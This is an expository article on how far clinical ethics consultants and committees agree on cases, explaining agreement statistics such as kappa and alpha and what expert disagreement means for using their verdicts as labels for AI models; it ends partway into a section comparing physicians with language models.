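# Disagreement among clinical ethics consultants and the limits it sets on learned moral judgment

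## What ethics consultants produce and how their agreement is measured

Clinical ethics consultation is a hospital service in which a person, team or committee helps resolve an ethical question about a patient's care. For example, a family may want a ventilator to stay on when the doctors think it should come off, or a patient may refuse a transfusion that would save her life. The consultants who advise on such cases come from medicine, nursing, chaplaincy, philosophy and other fields. When researchers have given several consultants the same written case, their advice has often differed. This matters to hospitals and to developers of AI systems, for whom experts' verdicts are an obvious source of labels, the answers used to train a model or to score it. How much a model can learn from those labels depends partly on how far the experts agree. Researchers can measure that agreement only if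 each consultant gives a verdict, and consultants often do not give one.

Clinical ethics consultation took shape in the United States. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court endorsed hospital ethics committees in the case of Karen Quinlan, and in 1983 a presidential commission wrote that such committees should offer a "non-binding advisory recommendation" (Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi, *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, 2018). Individual consultants and small teams at the bedside came later.

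### Who asks and who answers

For *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2022) contacted a sample of 600 American general hospitals, and 462 took part. They estimated that 86.3% of such hospitals have a consultation service and that about 27,000 people carry out about 68,000 case consultations a year. The median service handled three cases in the year before the survey, but the median at hospitals with 500 beds or more was 32. Among services with any cases, a small team usually handles consultations in 65.1% of hospitals, a single consultant in 18.6% and the full ethics committee in 16.3%.

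Physicians and nurses each make up about a quarter of the people who do ethics consultation, philosophers 2.8%, and people with the title of ethicist 2.0%. Only 8.0% had finished a fellowship or degree programme in bioethics, and 41.3% had learned the work without direct supervision. "Ethics expert" is therefore a loose category, and a study that recruits full-time ethicists from teaching hospitals samples a small part of it.

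Every hospital in the survey let anyone involved in a case ask for a consultation. In practice, doctors may make most of the requests. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) analysed records from the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, where doctors made 81.1% of the requests, relatives 9.5% and nurses 4.9%. Only one request came from a patient. Under the American Medical Association's position in *Ethics Consultations*, consultants advise and educate, and patients and doctors may turn down their recommendations.

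### What comes out

Suppose the family of an unconscious man wants his dialysis to continue and his doctors want to stop. One consultant might recommend a single action, such as stopping after a week's trial. Another might set out a range of permissible options, including both continuing and stopping, and leave the choice to the man's legal surrogate. A third might mediate without recommending anything, bringing the family and doctors together, clearing up misunderstandings about the prognosis, and letting them reach their own plan.

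In the American survey, services recommended a single best action in 46.3% of cases on average, described a range of acceptable actions in 49.6% and made no specific recommendation in 4.1%. Hospitals differed widely. In 14.6% of them the service never recommended a single best action, and in 7.7% it always did. One informant per hospital supplied these figures, presumably from memory, so they are unlikely to be accurate to a tenth of a percent.

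Part of the spread comes from doctrine. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the largest professional body in the field, favours what it calls ethics facilitation. In the review draft of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, the consultant identifies the ethical question, reads the medical record and relevant guidelines, gathers the facts and everyone's values, sets out the acceptable options with a rationale for each, and helps the parties towards a decision. The consultant may also make recommendations, most often about process (try to reach the patient's daughter, assess whether the patient can decide for himself), and should speak up against an unethical plan. But ASBH reserves single verdicts on what to do for "some relatively simple cases" in which only one of the proposed courses is justifiable, and it cautions consultants against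 naming one course where several are acceptable. If consultants follow this advice, they will give single verdicts mostly in the easier cases and lists of options in the harder ones, where an outsider would most like to know what the experts think.

Gasparetto and colleagues describe a long dispute between "soft" models, in which the consultant facilitates or mediates, and "hard" models, in which the consultant recommends the ethically best course, as any other clinical specialist would recommend a treatment. Defenders of the soft models argue that ethics has no body of certain knowledge that could justify an expert's verdict, and that in a society with many moral outlooks nobody is in a position to rule between them. Gasparetto and colleagues reply that "neutrality" conflates several ideas. They hold that a consultant should be impartial towards the people involved and transparent about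 the arguments, but cannot be indifferent to the values at stake or to the outcome, because the job is to promote the patient's good. In their view, a recommendation is advice that the parties remain free to reject, and a consultant may even offer a personal opinion if she makes clear that it is her own. The dispute affects what researchers can collect, since a consultant who follows a soft model may hold a firm view of a case without recording it.

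The ethics consultation service in Aachen carried out 243 consultations between September 2008 and December 2019. Of the 236 with a recorded outcome, 131 (55.5%) ended in a recommendation. The service begins every case with facilitation and moves to a recommendation if the clients ask for one or if the plan they have reached looks ethically unsupportable. Clients requested all 131 recommendations, and the consultants never had to step in against an unsupportable plan.

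The likelihood of a recommendation varied with who requested the consultation and whether relatives attended. Physicians' requests led to a recommendation 61.9% of the time, compared with 26.2% for everyone else's. The rate was 47.2% when relatives attended and 72.1% when they did not. A dataset built from this service's recommendations would therefore omit nearly half the caseload and over-represent cases that doctors brought and cases that professionals discussed without relatives. Even 55.5% overstates the share of cases with comparable verdicts, because Schmitz and colleagues count advice on process as a recommendation alongside advice on treatment. These figures come from one hospital. The American figure for "no recommendation" is 4.1%, far below Aachen's 44.5%, but the American questionnaire had a middle category, the range of options, which Aachen's yes-or-no entry lacked.

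### Turning a judgment into a label

Consultants who do reach a verdict can draw on a common vocabulary, the four principles proposed by the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Autonomy is a person's capacity to make her own considered decisions, which others must respect. Beneficence is doing the patient good, nonmaleficence is not doing harm, and justice is fairness, for instance in sharing out scarce treatment. Gillon (1994) explains in *Medical ethics* that each principle is "prima facie", meaning that it binds unless it conflicts with another. When two conflict, as when a patient refuses a treatment that would help her, the approach gives no method for choosing between them, a point Gillon conceded again in a later defence of the principles. Two consultants can therefore recognise all the same considerations in a case and still reach different verdicts.

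A researcher would turn that verdict into a label by reading the consultation record and choosing the action it recommends from a fixed list. Fox and colleagues found that services record 80.7% of consultations in the patient's medical record; 51.6% of all consultations get a detailed description or analysis there, and 29.2% get only a brief note. But each record holds one service's advice about one patient, and the same case rarely comes up twice, so researchers can't compute agreement from these single verdicts.

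To measure agreement, researchers can use a vignette, a short written case that every respondent reads in the same words. A well-known 1993 survey of consultants used this method. Respondents pick from a list of options or rate how acceptable each one is. The researcher can then keep every individual answer, only the majority answer, or the full split (such as 72% to 28%), which is called a soft label.

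The wording of the question can create disagreement or hide it. Suppose two consultants each think it is permissible either to stop dialysis or to continue it. If a researcher makes them choose one action, they may choose differently and count as disagreeing, but their answers will match if the researcher asks which actions are permissible.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs of experts who give the same verdict on a case, averaged over cases. If *n* experts judge a case and *n<sub>j</sub>* of them choose option *j*, the figure for that case is

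$$P = \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If ten consultants split seven to three, the fraction of pairs who agree is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 48/90, or 0.53. The leading share, the fraction who chose the most popular option, is 70%, so "70% agreement" and "53% agreement" can describe the same ten people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines raw agreement more strictly, as the fraction of items on which all annotators agree, so this case would count as zero.

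Raw agreement flatters raters who would often match by luck. Two people flipping coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters, takes the luck out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if each rater gave each verdict at their usual rate but without regard to the case. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

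In a hypothetical example, consultants A and B each judge whether to withdraw or continue life support in 100 vignettes, which are fairly balanced between the two answers.

| Balanced set | B: withdraw | B: continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: withdraw | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: continue | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A and B agree on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 cases, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.80. A chooses withdrawal in 60% of cases and B in 50%, so by chance both would choose it in 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of cases. Both would choose continuation by chance in 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of cases. *p<sub>e</sub>* is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

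Suppose A and B now judge another 100 vignettes, most of them about competent patients who want their ventilator turned off, so that withdrawal is the usual answer.

| Lopsided set | B: withdraw | B: continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: withdraw | 78 | 15 | 93 |
| A: continue | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Raw agreement is again 0.80, but chance agreement is now 0.93 × 0.83 + 0.07 × 0.17 = 0.784, so kappa falls to 0.016 / 0.216, or about 0.07.

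*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, notes that the literature calls this the kappa paradox. The low figure is more than an artefact, because at least one of the two consultants chose continuation in 22 of the lopsided cases and both did so in only two. They agree on the usual recommendation but hardly at all on the exceptions, which may be what a hospital wants to know about.

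The same thing happens in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses the verdicts of two examiners who looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged each dog fit or unfit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs (88%), yet kappa was 0.18, because 52 of those agreements were on "fit". When Kowalska and colleagues changed the agreements to 27 fit and 26 unfit and kept the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77. One remedy they describe is to report agreement separately for each answer. In the original data, it was 94% for "fit" and 22% for "unfit".

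Kappas from two surveys of consultants are therefore hard to compare if one survey used mostly one-sided cases. The usual cut-offs do not help much either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.6 as acceptable and 0.8 as strong, but as James notes, no such thresholds are generally accepted.

Surveys usually have many respondents, and for them there is Fleiss' kappa. It takes the pairwise figure *P* from above, averages it over all the cases, and corrects it using *q<sub>j</sub>*, the share of all verdicts in the study that went to option *j*:

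$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - \sum_j q_j^2}{1 - \sum_j q_j^2}$$

Because it pools everyone's verdicts to estimate chance, it ignores the fact that A may be readier than B to withdraw treatment.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some answers are missing, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. When two raters answer everything, alpha is nearly identical to Cohen's kappa, though James treats them as exactly the same. They differ slightly because alpha pools the two raters' verdicts when estimating chance disagreement. For the balanced set, alpha is 0.598 and kappa is 0.600.

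When experts give numerical ratings, such as how acceptable withdrawal is from 1 to 7, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between raters or noise, and it can be calculated for a single rater or for a panel's average. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a paper on the judgments of language models, reports that human annotators' grades had an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator, below the level that Krippendorff considers reliable, and an ICC of 0.802 for the panel's average, which counts as good. When annotators in the same project picked a winner, pairs of them agreed 72.1% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421. On one yes-or-no question, which they answered yes only 11.8% of the time, kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1,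 which depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could think the annotators were either poor or excellent.

Entropy measures how divided the experts are on a single case. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of experts who chose option *j*, the entropy is −Σ *p<sub>j</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*, in bits. A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two options has 1, and a 72–28 split has 0.86. Entropy also depends on how the minority divides, so splits of 60–40 and 60–20–20 have the same leading share but entropies of 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

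### Agreeing and being right

All of these statistics measure reliability, which is whether the experts agree, and none measures validity, which is whether they are right. Fifty consultants with the same training and textbook could give identical verdicts on every vignette, for a kappa of 1, and share the same mistakes. Disagreement is slightly more informative about validity, but only if we assume that a case has exactly one right answer. A 60–40 split then means that at least 40% of the experts are wrong, whereas if both options are permissible, perhaps none of them are.

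Ethicists disagree about what would make a consultant's recommendation right. Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, distinguishes "Real Ethics", which aims at moral truth, from "Conventional Ethics", which aims at conformity with the norms settled on by the profession, the law and hospital policy, and argues that the conventional kind dominates practice. Mark Aulisio and Robert Arnold, two of the main writers of ASBH's standards, have written that consultation should not aim at moral truth and that its usual question is who should be allowed to decide. In Aulisio's example, a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood, and the consultant upholds the refusal without judging whether the belief behind it is true. The label "respect the refusal" then records who has the authority to choose, so a model trained on it would learn nothing about whether the choice was good.

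Shea objects that the conventional reading leaves out the question troubled families and doctors bring, which is what they ought to do, and that its norms rest on a contested view of autonomy. The objection has force, but the conventional reading has the practical advantage that researchers can check a verdict against statutes, professional codes and hospital policy. They have nothing comparable for checking moral truth. Conventional norms also change over time. An earlier edition of ASBH's standards gives the example of telling patients about a medical error that seriously harmed them, which it describes as a relatively new duty. If consultants had unanimously advised silence before this duty was accepted, their verdicts would have been perfectly reliable but wrong by the present standard.

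## How far consultants and committees agree

Researchers have seldom given the same case to several ethics consultants or committees. Four studies did so between 1993 and 2024, using eleven cases in all. Their respondents tended to approach a case in similar ways but often reached different conclusions. None of the studies is large or varied enough for a firm estimate of how much consultants and committees disagree.

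### Seven vignettes about one condition

The 1993 survey is still the best known of these. Researchers gave seven vignettes about a patient in a persistent vegetative state to people at the annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, which later merged with other bodies to form ASBH. Such a patient is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness, and can live for years on tube feeding. The vignettes differed in what the family wanted and in what the patient had asked for in her advance directive, a document that sets out a person's wishes in case she later can't decide for herself. Respondents gave their recommendation about life-prolonging treatment.

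The respondents broadly agreed on one of the seven vignettes. In that vignette, the directive and the family both called for stopping treatment, and 93% of respondents recommended stopping all of it. Two respondents picked at random would therefore have made the same recommendation about 87% of the time. Recommendations varied considerably on the other six vignettes.

In the vignette that produced agreement, the patient's instructions matched the family's wishes, and hospitals presumably have little need of a consultant in such cases. The patient's wishes were an important influence on recommendations throughout the survey, yet no respondent followed her directive in all seven vignettes. Every respondent let another consideration outweigh the directive at some point, and they evidently differed on when it should.

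Even the 93% depends on how finely the researchers sorted the answers. "Stopping all treatment" excludes both a respondent who would turn off a ventilator but keep the feeding tube and one who would continue everything. If the researchers had asked only whether to stop any treatment, they might have found near unanimity.

Only 62% of respondents were ethics consultants, while 81% sat on an ethics committee (at least 43% did both), so the results partly describe people who are interested in consultation but don't practise it. The number of respondents is also unclear. The researchers reported 154 subjects and a 77% response rate, which could mean 154 responses from 200 people or about 119 from 154, so the sample included either about 95 consultants or about 74. People who attend a specialist meeting probably read the same literature and hear the same talks. The wider population of consultants,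 few of whom have a degree or fellowship in bioethics, could well disagree more than the respondents did.

The researchers also tried to check the recommendations against published guidelines, but found most of them too equivocal to use. This is a problem for the view that a verdict is right when it conforms to accepted norms, because the norms of the time didn't settle these cases.

The figures could have changed since 1993, because ASBH has published standards and courts and legislatures have had three more decades to clarify the law. *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) is a follow-up study that may show whether consultants had converged by then. PubMed, the main index of medical research, lists the article without an abstract, and a search for its results found no figures.

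### Committees in Norway and Japan

A committee discusses a case before it answers, so its answer might depend less on the quirks of individual members. Researchers in Norway tested something close to this by sending a written end-of-life case to every clinical ethics committee in the country. They asked each committee to handle the case as if it were real and report its discussion in writing.

Most of the committees worked through the case systematically, and all stressed good communication with the patient's next of kin. But their conclusions varied. They differed in how they interpreted the medical facts and how they dealt with the possibility that the patient was suffering, and some didn't know the relevant law well enough. So at least part of the variation came from mistakes that a lawyer could have corrected, rather than from a clash of values.

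The researchers included every committee in the country, which avoided the selection problem of the 1993 survey. But they used only one case, so nobody can tell whether it was unusually divisive. They also designed the exercise as a practical way to evaluate committees and guide their members' training, so the result describes the reports rather than measuring agreement.

Shimizu, Higa and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-facility comparative study of agreement contents on ethical issues*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave two simulated cases to 12 Japanese hospitals with experience of ethics consultation and compared what the participants at each hospital agreed on. They worried that people might question the point of consultations if different hospitals' solutions to the same case were not broadly similar.

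Many of the hospitals emphasised building a relationship with the patient and family. They would then draw on it to explore what the patient wanted, or would have wanted, before discussing the best course of action. In both cases the hospitals prioritised preserving life and its quality while the patient's wishes were unclear. Shimizu and colleagues concluded that the hospitals differed in detail but showed "a certain degree of similarity".

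The Norwegian and Japanese results are compatible because the two research teams based their main conclusions on different parts of the advice. Suppose two committees consider a man who can no longer swallow and has left no instructions. Both advise the doctors to meet the family, find out what he would have wanted and reconsider in a week. If nothing emerges, one committee recommends inserting a feeding tube and the other recommends against it. The two reports share an overall approach but reach opposite final recommendations, so researchers could correctly call them similar or opposed, depending on which part they compared.

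The Japanese hospitals also agreed partly on a temporary step, keeping the patient alive while finding out more, which is easier to agree on than what to do once there is nothing more to find out. Selection may have helped too, since Shimizu and colleagues chose experienced hospitals, while the Norwegian researchers included every committee there was. Qualitative comparison has no fixed threshold for similarity, so another team could have put more weight on the differences among the same 12 sets of conclusions.

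The shared part of the advice is worth more when it is specific. "Communicate well with the family" is sound advice in nearly every case, and a committee could give it without reading the case. As with the lopsided set of vignettes, agreement on the usual answer shows little about whether committees can tell one case from another. The Japanese hospitals' preference for preserving life is more informative, since a hospital could have leaned the other way. But they leaned the same way in both cases, and with only two cases it's hard to know whether they were responding to these particular patients or applying a general default.

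### Four experts and one patient

In *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008) studied only four experts but recorded their reasoning in detail. They recruited one physician and one ethicist each from the United States and Japan, and interviewed each expert for three to four hours in total. They also had each national pair write a joint recommendation on one case. The pairs then exchanged recommendations and met to discuss them.

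The case is fictional but based on a real one from Japan. Mineko Sakata is 92 and has Alzheimer's disease. She is bedridden, drowsy day and night, and can no longer chew or swallow. She keeps pulling out the tube in her nose. Her doctors recommend a gastrostomy, a feeding tube placed through the abdominal wall into the stomach. Her daughter-in-law Fujiko, who looked after her at home, doesn't want it. Fujiko says much of Mineko's love of life came from food and that being unable to eat means the end of Mineko's life, but she is reluctant to make the final decision. Fujiko's son Joji, who works in the United States, would accept the gastrostomy if it kept his grandmother from starving. Mineko left no indication of what she wanted.

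The American pair recommended giving comfort care only, without attempting resuscitation, and trying again to reach Joji. The Japanese pair recommended that a nutrition team look for ways to feed Mineko by mouth and that she also receive a drip into a vein in the arm or leg. They did not suggest contacting Joji because they assumed that Fujiko should decide.

The four agreed on a good deal before they reached that point. They all judged that Mineko could not decide for herself, and thought the doctors should respect her surrogate's wishes as far as possible, provided those wishes reflected Mineko's preferences and not the surrogate's own. Both pairs wanted the family and staff to reach a consensus, and the Japanese ethicist remarked afterwards that their approaches had been "closer than expected".

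They disagreed about whether artificial feeding would do the patient any good. The American physician called it futile and cited growing evidence that tube feeding doesn't work in late-stage Alzheimer's. The Japanese physician thought it "socially important that the patient be kept alive" as long as she had relatives who wished it. They also disagreed about whether she was dying. The Americans considered late-stage Alzheimer's a terminal illness like cancer. The Japanese physician pointed out that such a patient might live another two or three years with active feeding, whereas no amount of nutrition saves someone with terminal cancer. Nagao and colleagues attributed some of the disagreement to the two countries' laws and palliative care systems.

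Neither pair recommended the gastrostomy that the hospital had proposed, although their recommendations look like opposites. According to the case notes, a drip alone would lead to death within a few weeks, so the Japanese plan could have ended much as the American one would if attempts at feeding by mouth failed. A researcher would count the two pairs as agreeing if the only thing recorded was whether they recommended gastrostomy, but as disagreeing if it was whether they recommended artificial fluids. Anyone turning consultants' advice into labels has to make this kind of choice, and it can change the measured agreement on a case from complete to none.

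The joint recommendations also hid differences within each pair. At first the physicians were ready to answer from the information they had, while the ethicists found it hard to choose a treatment without knowing more. In the Japanese pair, the physician favoured the drip and the ethicist favoured the nutrition team, and their joint recommendation included both. If committees often settle their differences this way, a dataset of their recommendations will make the members look more united than they were.

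Nagao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only four experts and one case, and that other experts from the same countries might have answered differently. They also told each pair to treat the case as if it had happened in their own country, so the pairs were answering under different laws, and some of the difference between them may not be moral disagreement. Experience was uneven too, since the American physician had handled more than 500 consultations and the Japanese physician about five. The study found that both pairs practised "ethics facilitation", but two of its authors, Mark Aulisio and Stuart Youngner, had earlier co-written a position paper on the nature and goals of ethics consultation for the task force behind the American standards, and may therefore have been quick to recognise facilitation.

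The works that consultants cite offer some indirect evidence of how far they agree. In a pilot study, *On what grounds?*, Turner, Brummett and Salter asked consultants and teachers of ethics which references they used, and found "extensive variation and minimal overlap" even on the same topic. Different references need not mean different advice. Turner told Stacey Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, that on the standards for surrogate decisions people had cited different textbooks that made the same point. On treatment that doctors consider potentially inappropriate, however, the different references reflected real disagreement. Turner and colleagues leave to future research how often consultants who cite different works also give different advice.

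### Opinions about issues

Surveys of bioethicists' general opinions have much larger samples. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 824 Americans who had either presented at ASBH's conference in 2021 or 2022 or belonged to a graduate or fellowship programme in bioethics. In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compare those results with their own survey of 200 scholars who write for bioethics journals or help edit them.

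The American respondents came closest to consensus in holding that a clinician may not give life-saving care to an adult who is capable of deciding and has refused it. In the other survey, 95% similarly agreed that patients should be allowed to refuse treatment that would benefit them. Of the Americans, 87% thought abortion ethically permissible, but 59% thought the same of doctors helping patients end their own lives at the patients' request. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists payment for blood donors as another question that divided the Americans.

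These shares imply that, if the rest of the sample took the opposite view, two randomly chosen American bioethicists would agree on abortion about 77% of the time and on assisted dying about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from tossing coins. The most evenly split clinical question in the comparison, from the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, was whether to allow puberty blockers for children with gender dysphoria. On that question, 35% agreed, 33.5% disagreed and 31.5% could not say or did not know the issue well enough. Two randomly chosen respondents would give the same answer about a third of the time, which is about the lowest rate possible with three options.

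These numbers measure agreement in consultants' opinions, which can differ from agreement in their advice on cases. A consultant may think assisted dying is permissible but be unable to recommend it because it is illegal where she works. Another may believe that abortion is wrong and still advise a hospital to respect a patient's lawful choice because, on ASBH's account of the job, the hospital has not asked for the consultant's own view of abortion. Consultants like these would disagree in an opinion survey but might give the same advice at the bedside.

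Consultants can also agree on a principle but disagree about a case. Almost everyone accepts that a capable adult may refuse treatment, but a consultation often starts because nobody is sure whether the patient is capable. Two consultants who accept this principle can still disagree about a frightened man with a fever who refuses an amputation and can't quite explain why. In the 1993 survey, the patient could no longer speak for herself, and respondents' recommendations differed even though they generally respected her wishes.

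The choice of sample also matters. Many bioethicists never advise on a case, and most of the roughly 27,000 people who do consultations in American hospitals have probably never presented at a bioethics conference. Results differed even between the two groups of bioethicists. Among the Americans, 87% thought abortion permissible, compared with 77.5% of the journal authors and editors, who answered on a five-point scale and probably included people from other countries.

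### Agreement about quality

If consultants disagree about cases, a hospital might want to listen to the better consultants, and an AI developer might want to give those consultants' labels more weight. Either approach works only if people can agree on which consultations are good. Most of the relevant evidence comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system and has its own national centre for health care ethics.

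Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues, in *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, developed a way to grade a consultation from its written record. A rater considers four parts of the record: the ethics question, the information gathered about the case, the ethical analysis, and the conclusions or recommendations. The rater gives the record one overall score, from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong). Scores of 3 and 4 count as acceptable.

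Reliability between raters who used the tool was 43% on the four-level scale and 74% when they only had to choose between pass and fail, according to *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, an editorial by Magnus in the journal that published the tool. Magnus called the first figure poor and the second reasonable, and doubted that raters could ever agree on a fine-grained scale.

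Magnus doesn't name the statistic behind these percentages. If they are the share of scores that matched, some of the rise from 43% to 74% is due to chance, because raters with fewer options match more often by luck. Raters who scored at random and used each option equally often would match 25% of the time on four levels and 50% on pass or fail. Correcting for this in the same way as kappa gives about 0.24 for four levels and 0.48 for pass or fail. The second figure depends heavily on how many records passed. If raters passed 80% of them, chance agreement would be 68% and the corrected figure would be about 0.19.

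Training improves agreement up to a point. Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues (2018), in *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation*, ran a six-session online course for 28 ethics consultants. At each session the participants rated and discussed one or two consultation records, and the researchers compared their scores with those experts had already settled on. Their scores got closer to the experts' with practice. They were better at separating acceptable from unacceptable records than at giving the exact score, and better with very good or very bad records than with those in between. But only a minority reached the researchers' target of matching the experts at least 80% of the time.

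Each participant rated one or two records a session, for a total of six to twelve, which is very few for judging anyone's accuracy. A rater who would match the experts 80% of the time in the long run has nearly a one in three chance of falling below 80% on ten records. Some participants may therefore have missed or reached the target by chance. The result is still discouraging, since these were practising consultants who had volunteered for a course on this task.

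ASBH ran a pilot that graded consultants instead of single consultations. Candidates submitted portfolios of their work, and evaluators scored 23 of them. The organisers reported that the method was feasible and produced a reasonably wide spread of scores. That spread could come from real differences between candidates or from some evaluators being stricter than others, and an intraclass correlation or a similar statistic is needed to tell the two apart. Magnus pointed out that the pilot had trained its evaluators inconsistently, and thought it was perhaps a mistake to tell candidates whether they had passed. The next step was to be an oral examination, and he noted the practical difficulty that ASBH would need failed candidates to return and take it to find out whether the portfolio scores meant anything.

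Trainees using the Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) tool watch a video of a meeting in a simulated consultation and mark whether the consultant did each of 31 things, such as explaining her role to the family. *What Is the Minimal Competency for a Clinical Ethics Consult Simulation?*, by Wasson, Adams and colleagues, describes how a committee set the pass mark for one of the videos, which shows a dispute over futile treatment. For each item, the committee members estimated the probability that a minimally competent consultant would answer correctly, and they adjusted their estimates after seeing how 31 pilot users had done. The estimates averaged 80%, or between 24 and 25 points, and the committee set the pass mark at 24.

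Loyola University Chicago's *Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) Scoring Rubric* defines "done", "not done" and "done incorrectly" for each item according to what the tool's expert designers agreed on when they scored the video themselves. A trainee's score therefore measures how closely she matches that group. It can't show how often experts who had never discussed the video would agree with each other, because the answer key leaves out any differences the designers had before they agreed.

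None of these tools grades the verdict. Two records could contain opposite recommendations about Mineko Sakata's feeding and both earn a 4, if each consultant asked the right question, gathered the facts and argued carefully. Raters can therefore agree that both consultations were excellent even when the consultants disagree completely. Someone collecting labels might remove careless verdicts by dropping the poor consultations, but the remaining verdicts wouldn't necessarily agree any more than before.

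There is even some doubt about what a good consultation should achieve. In an online Delphi study, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds, participants identified ten objectives and five outcomes for evaluating American consultation services. Agreement on each of the five outcomes, including "principled consensus" and improved quality of life, was only moderate, which the researchers defined as at least 51%.

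### The missing measurement

Searches of PubMed and the wider web found no published study that reports a kappa, or any other chance-corrected measure of agreement, for the recommendations of ethics consultants. Reviews of the field suggest that few people have looked at such agreement. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* (Crico, Sanchini and colleagues, 2020) reviews 29 articles that assessed such committees. A third of the studies used satisfaction as an indicator, and others looked at perceived helpfulness, changes in patients' care or how often doctors followed the advice. The Norwegian study is one of the 29, but the review lists its measure as the adoption of a systematic approach, not agreement between committees. A theoretical article proposed consensus as a sign of success, but only among the members of a single committee.

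In *Evaluating assessment tools of the quality of clinical ethics consultations*, Yoon, Ong and colleagues (2020) reviewed 104 articles and called existing assessments "piecemeal". The methods they list include self-appraisal, questionnaires, feedback from families and staff, reviews of case reports, and trials comparing patients who had a consultation with patients who did not. None of the methods they list involves giving the same case to several consultants and counting how many agree. *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan* comes a little closer, but it compares consultants with the people who asked for their help, not with each other.

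The studies that did give one case to several respondents mostly couldn't have produced a useful kappa anyway. If there is only one case, the observed split and the chance estimate in Fleiss' kappa come from the same answers, and for *n* respondents who are not unanimous the formula always reduces to

$$\kappa_F = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

Ten committees judging one case would get a kappa of −0.11 whether they split nine to one or five to five. If they were unanimous, the formula would give zero divided by zero. The Norwegian study and the one by Nagao and colleagues each used a single case, so reanalysis could not give a meaningful kappa. Two cases, as in the Japanese study, are hardly better. The 1993 survey had seven cases and many more respondents, so a kappa could be calculated if someone still has the original answers, but it would only measure agreement about one medical condition.

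Even simple percentages are imprecise when panels are small. If nine of 12 hospitals (75%) make the same recommendation, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all similar hospitals runs from about 43% to 95%, so the recommendation might not have majority support among them.

Research on treatment decisions already offers a better way to study agreement. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* advises recruiting many clinicians with different backgrounds and levels of experience, from every specialty involved, and having them judge diverse patients. A recommendation is reliable if these different clinicians still agree on it. They don't have to be a representative sample, because the study isn't meant to find the right treatment by vote. The paper warns that even colleagues with the same training at the same hospital may recommend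 different treatments for the same patient.

An equivalent study of ethics consultants would need several dozen vignettes, both easy and hard, covering the range of problems that arise in hospitals. Each consultant would first mark every option she considered permissible and then choose the one she would recommend, so that researchers could separate disagreement about what is permissible from different choices among acceptable options. Consultants who work in committees could answer alone before the discussion and again after it. Asking some of the consultants the same questions a few months later would show how often they change their own answers, which limits how well they can be expected to agree with anyone else.

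Such a study would not be difficult or especially expensive, and researchers have already run similar studies with physicians. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, twelve physicians had an agreement rate of 55.9% on ethically ambiguous questions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), pairs of physicians agreed 59.0% of the time on whether an option promotes, violates or does not affect a given value.

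## How physicians and language models judge the same dilemmas

Studies of physicians supply the numbers that studies of ethics consultants lack. Several research teams have given both physicians and language models dozens of ethical dilemmas, enough to calculate a kappa. But most physicians never do an ethics consultation, and physicians make up about a quarter of the people who do them in American hospitals. None of the three panels in these studies was recruited for its experience in ethics. Ethics consultants given the same cases might agree more than these physicians did, or less.

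### Fifty dilemmas and 25 physicians

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak and colleagues built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 written dilemmas with two possible recommendations each. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, perhaps with serious disability, but it is too early to know how serious. Her parents want all treatment to continue, but several clinicians think the procedures and sedation have become disproportionate. The physician must choose between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube that day to give comfort care, both of which hospital policy and state law permit.

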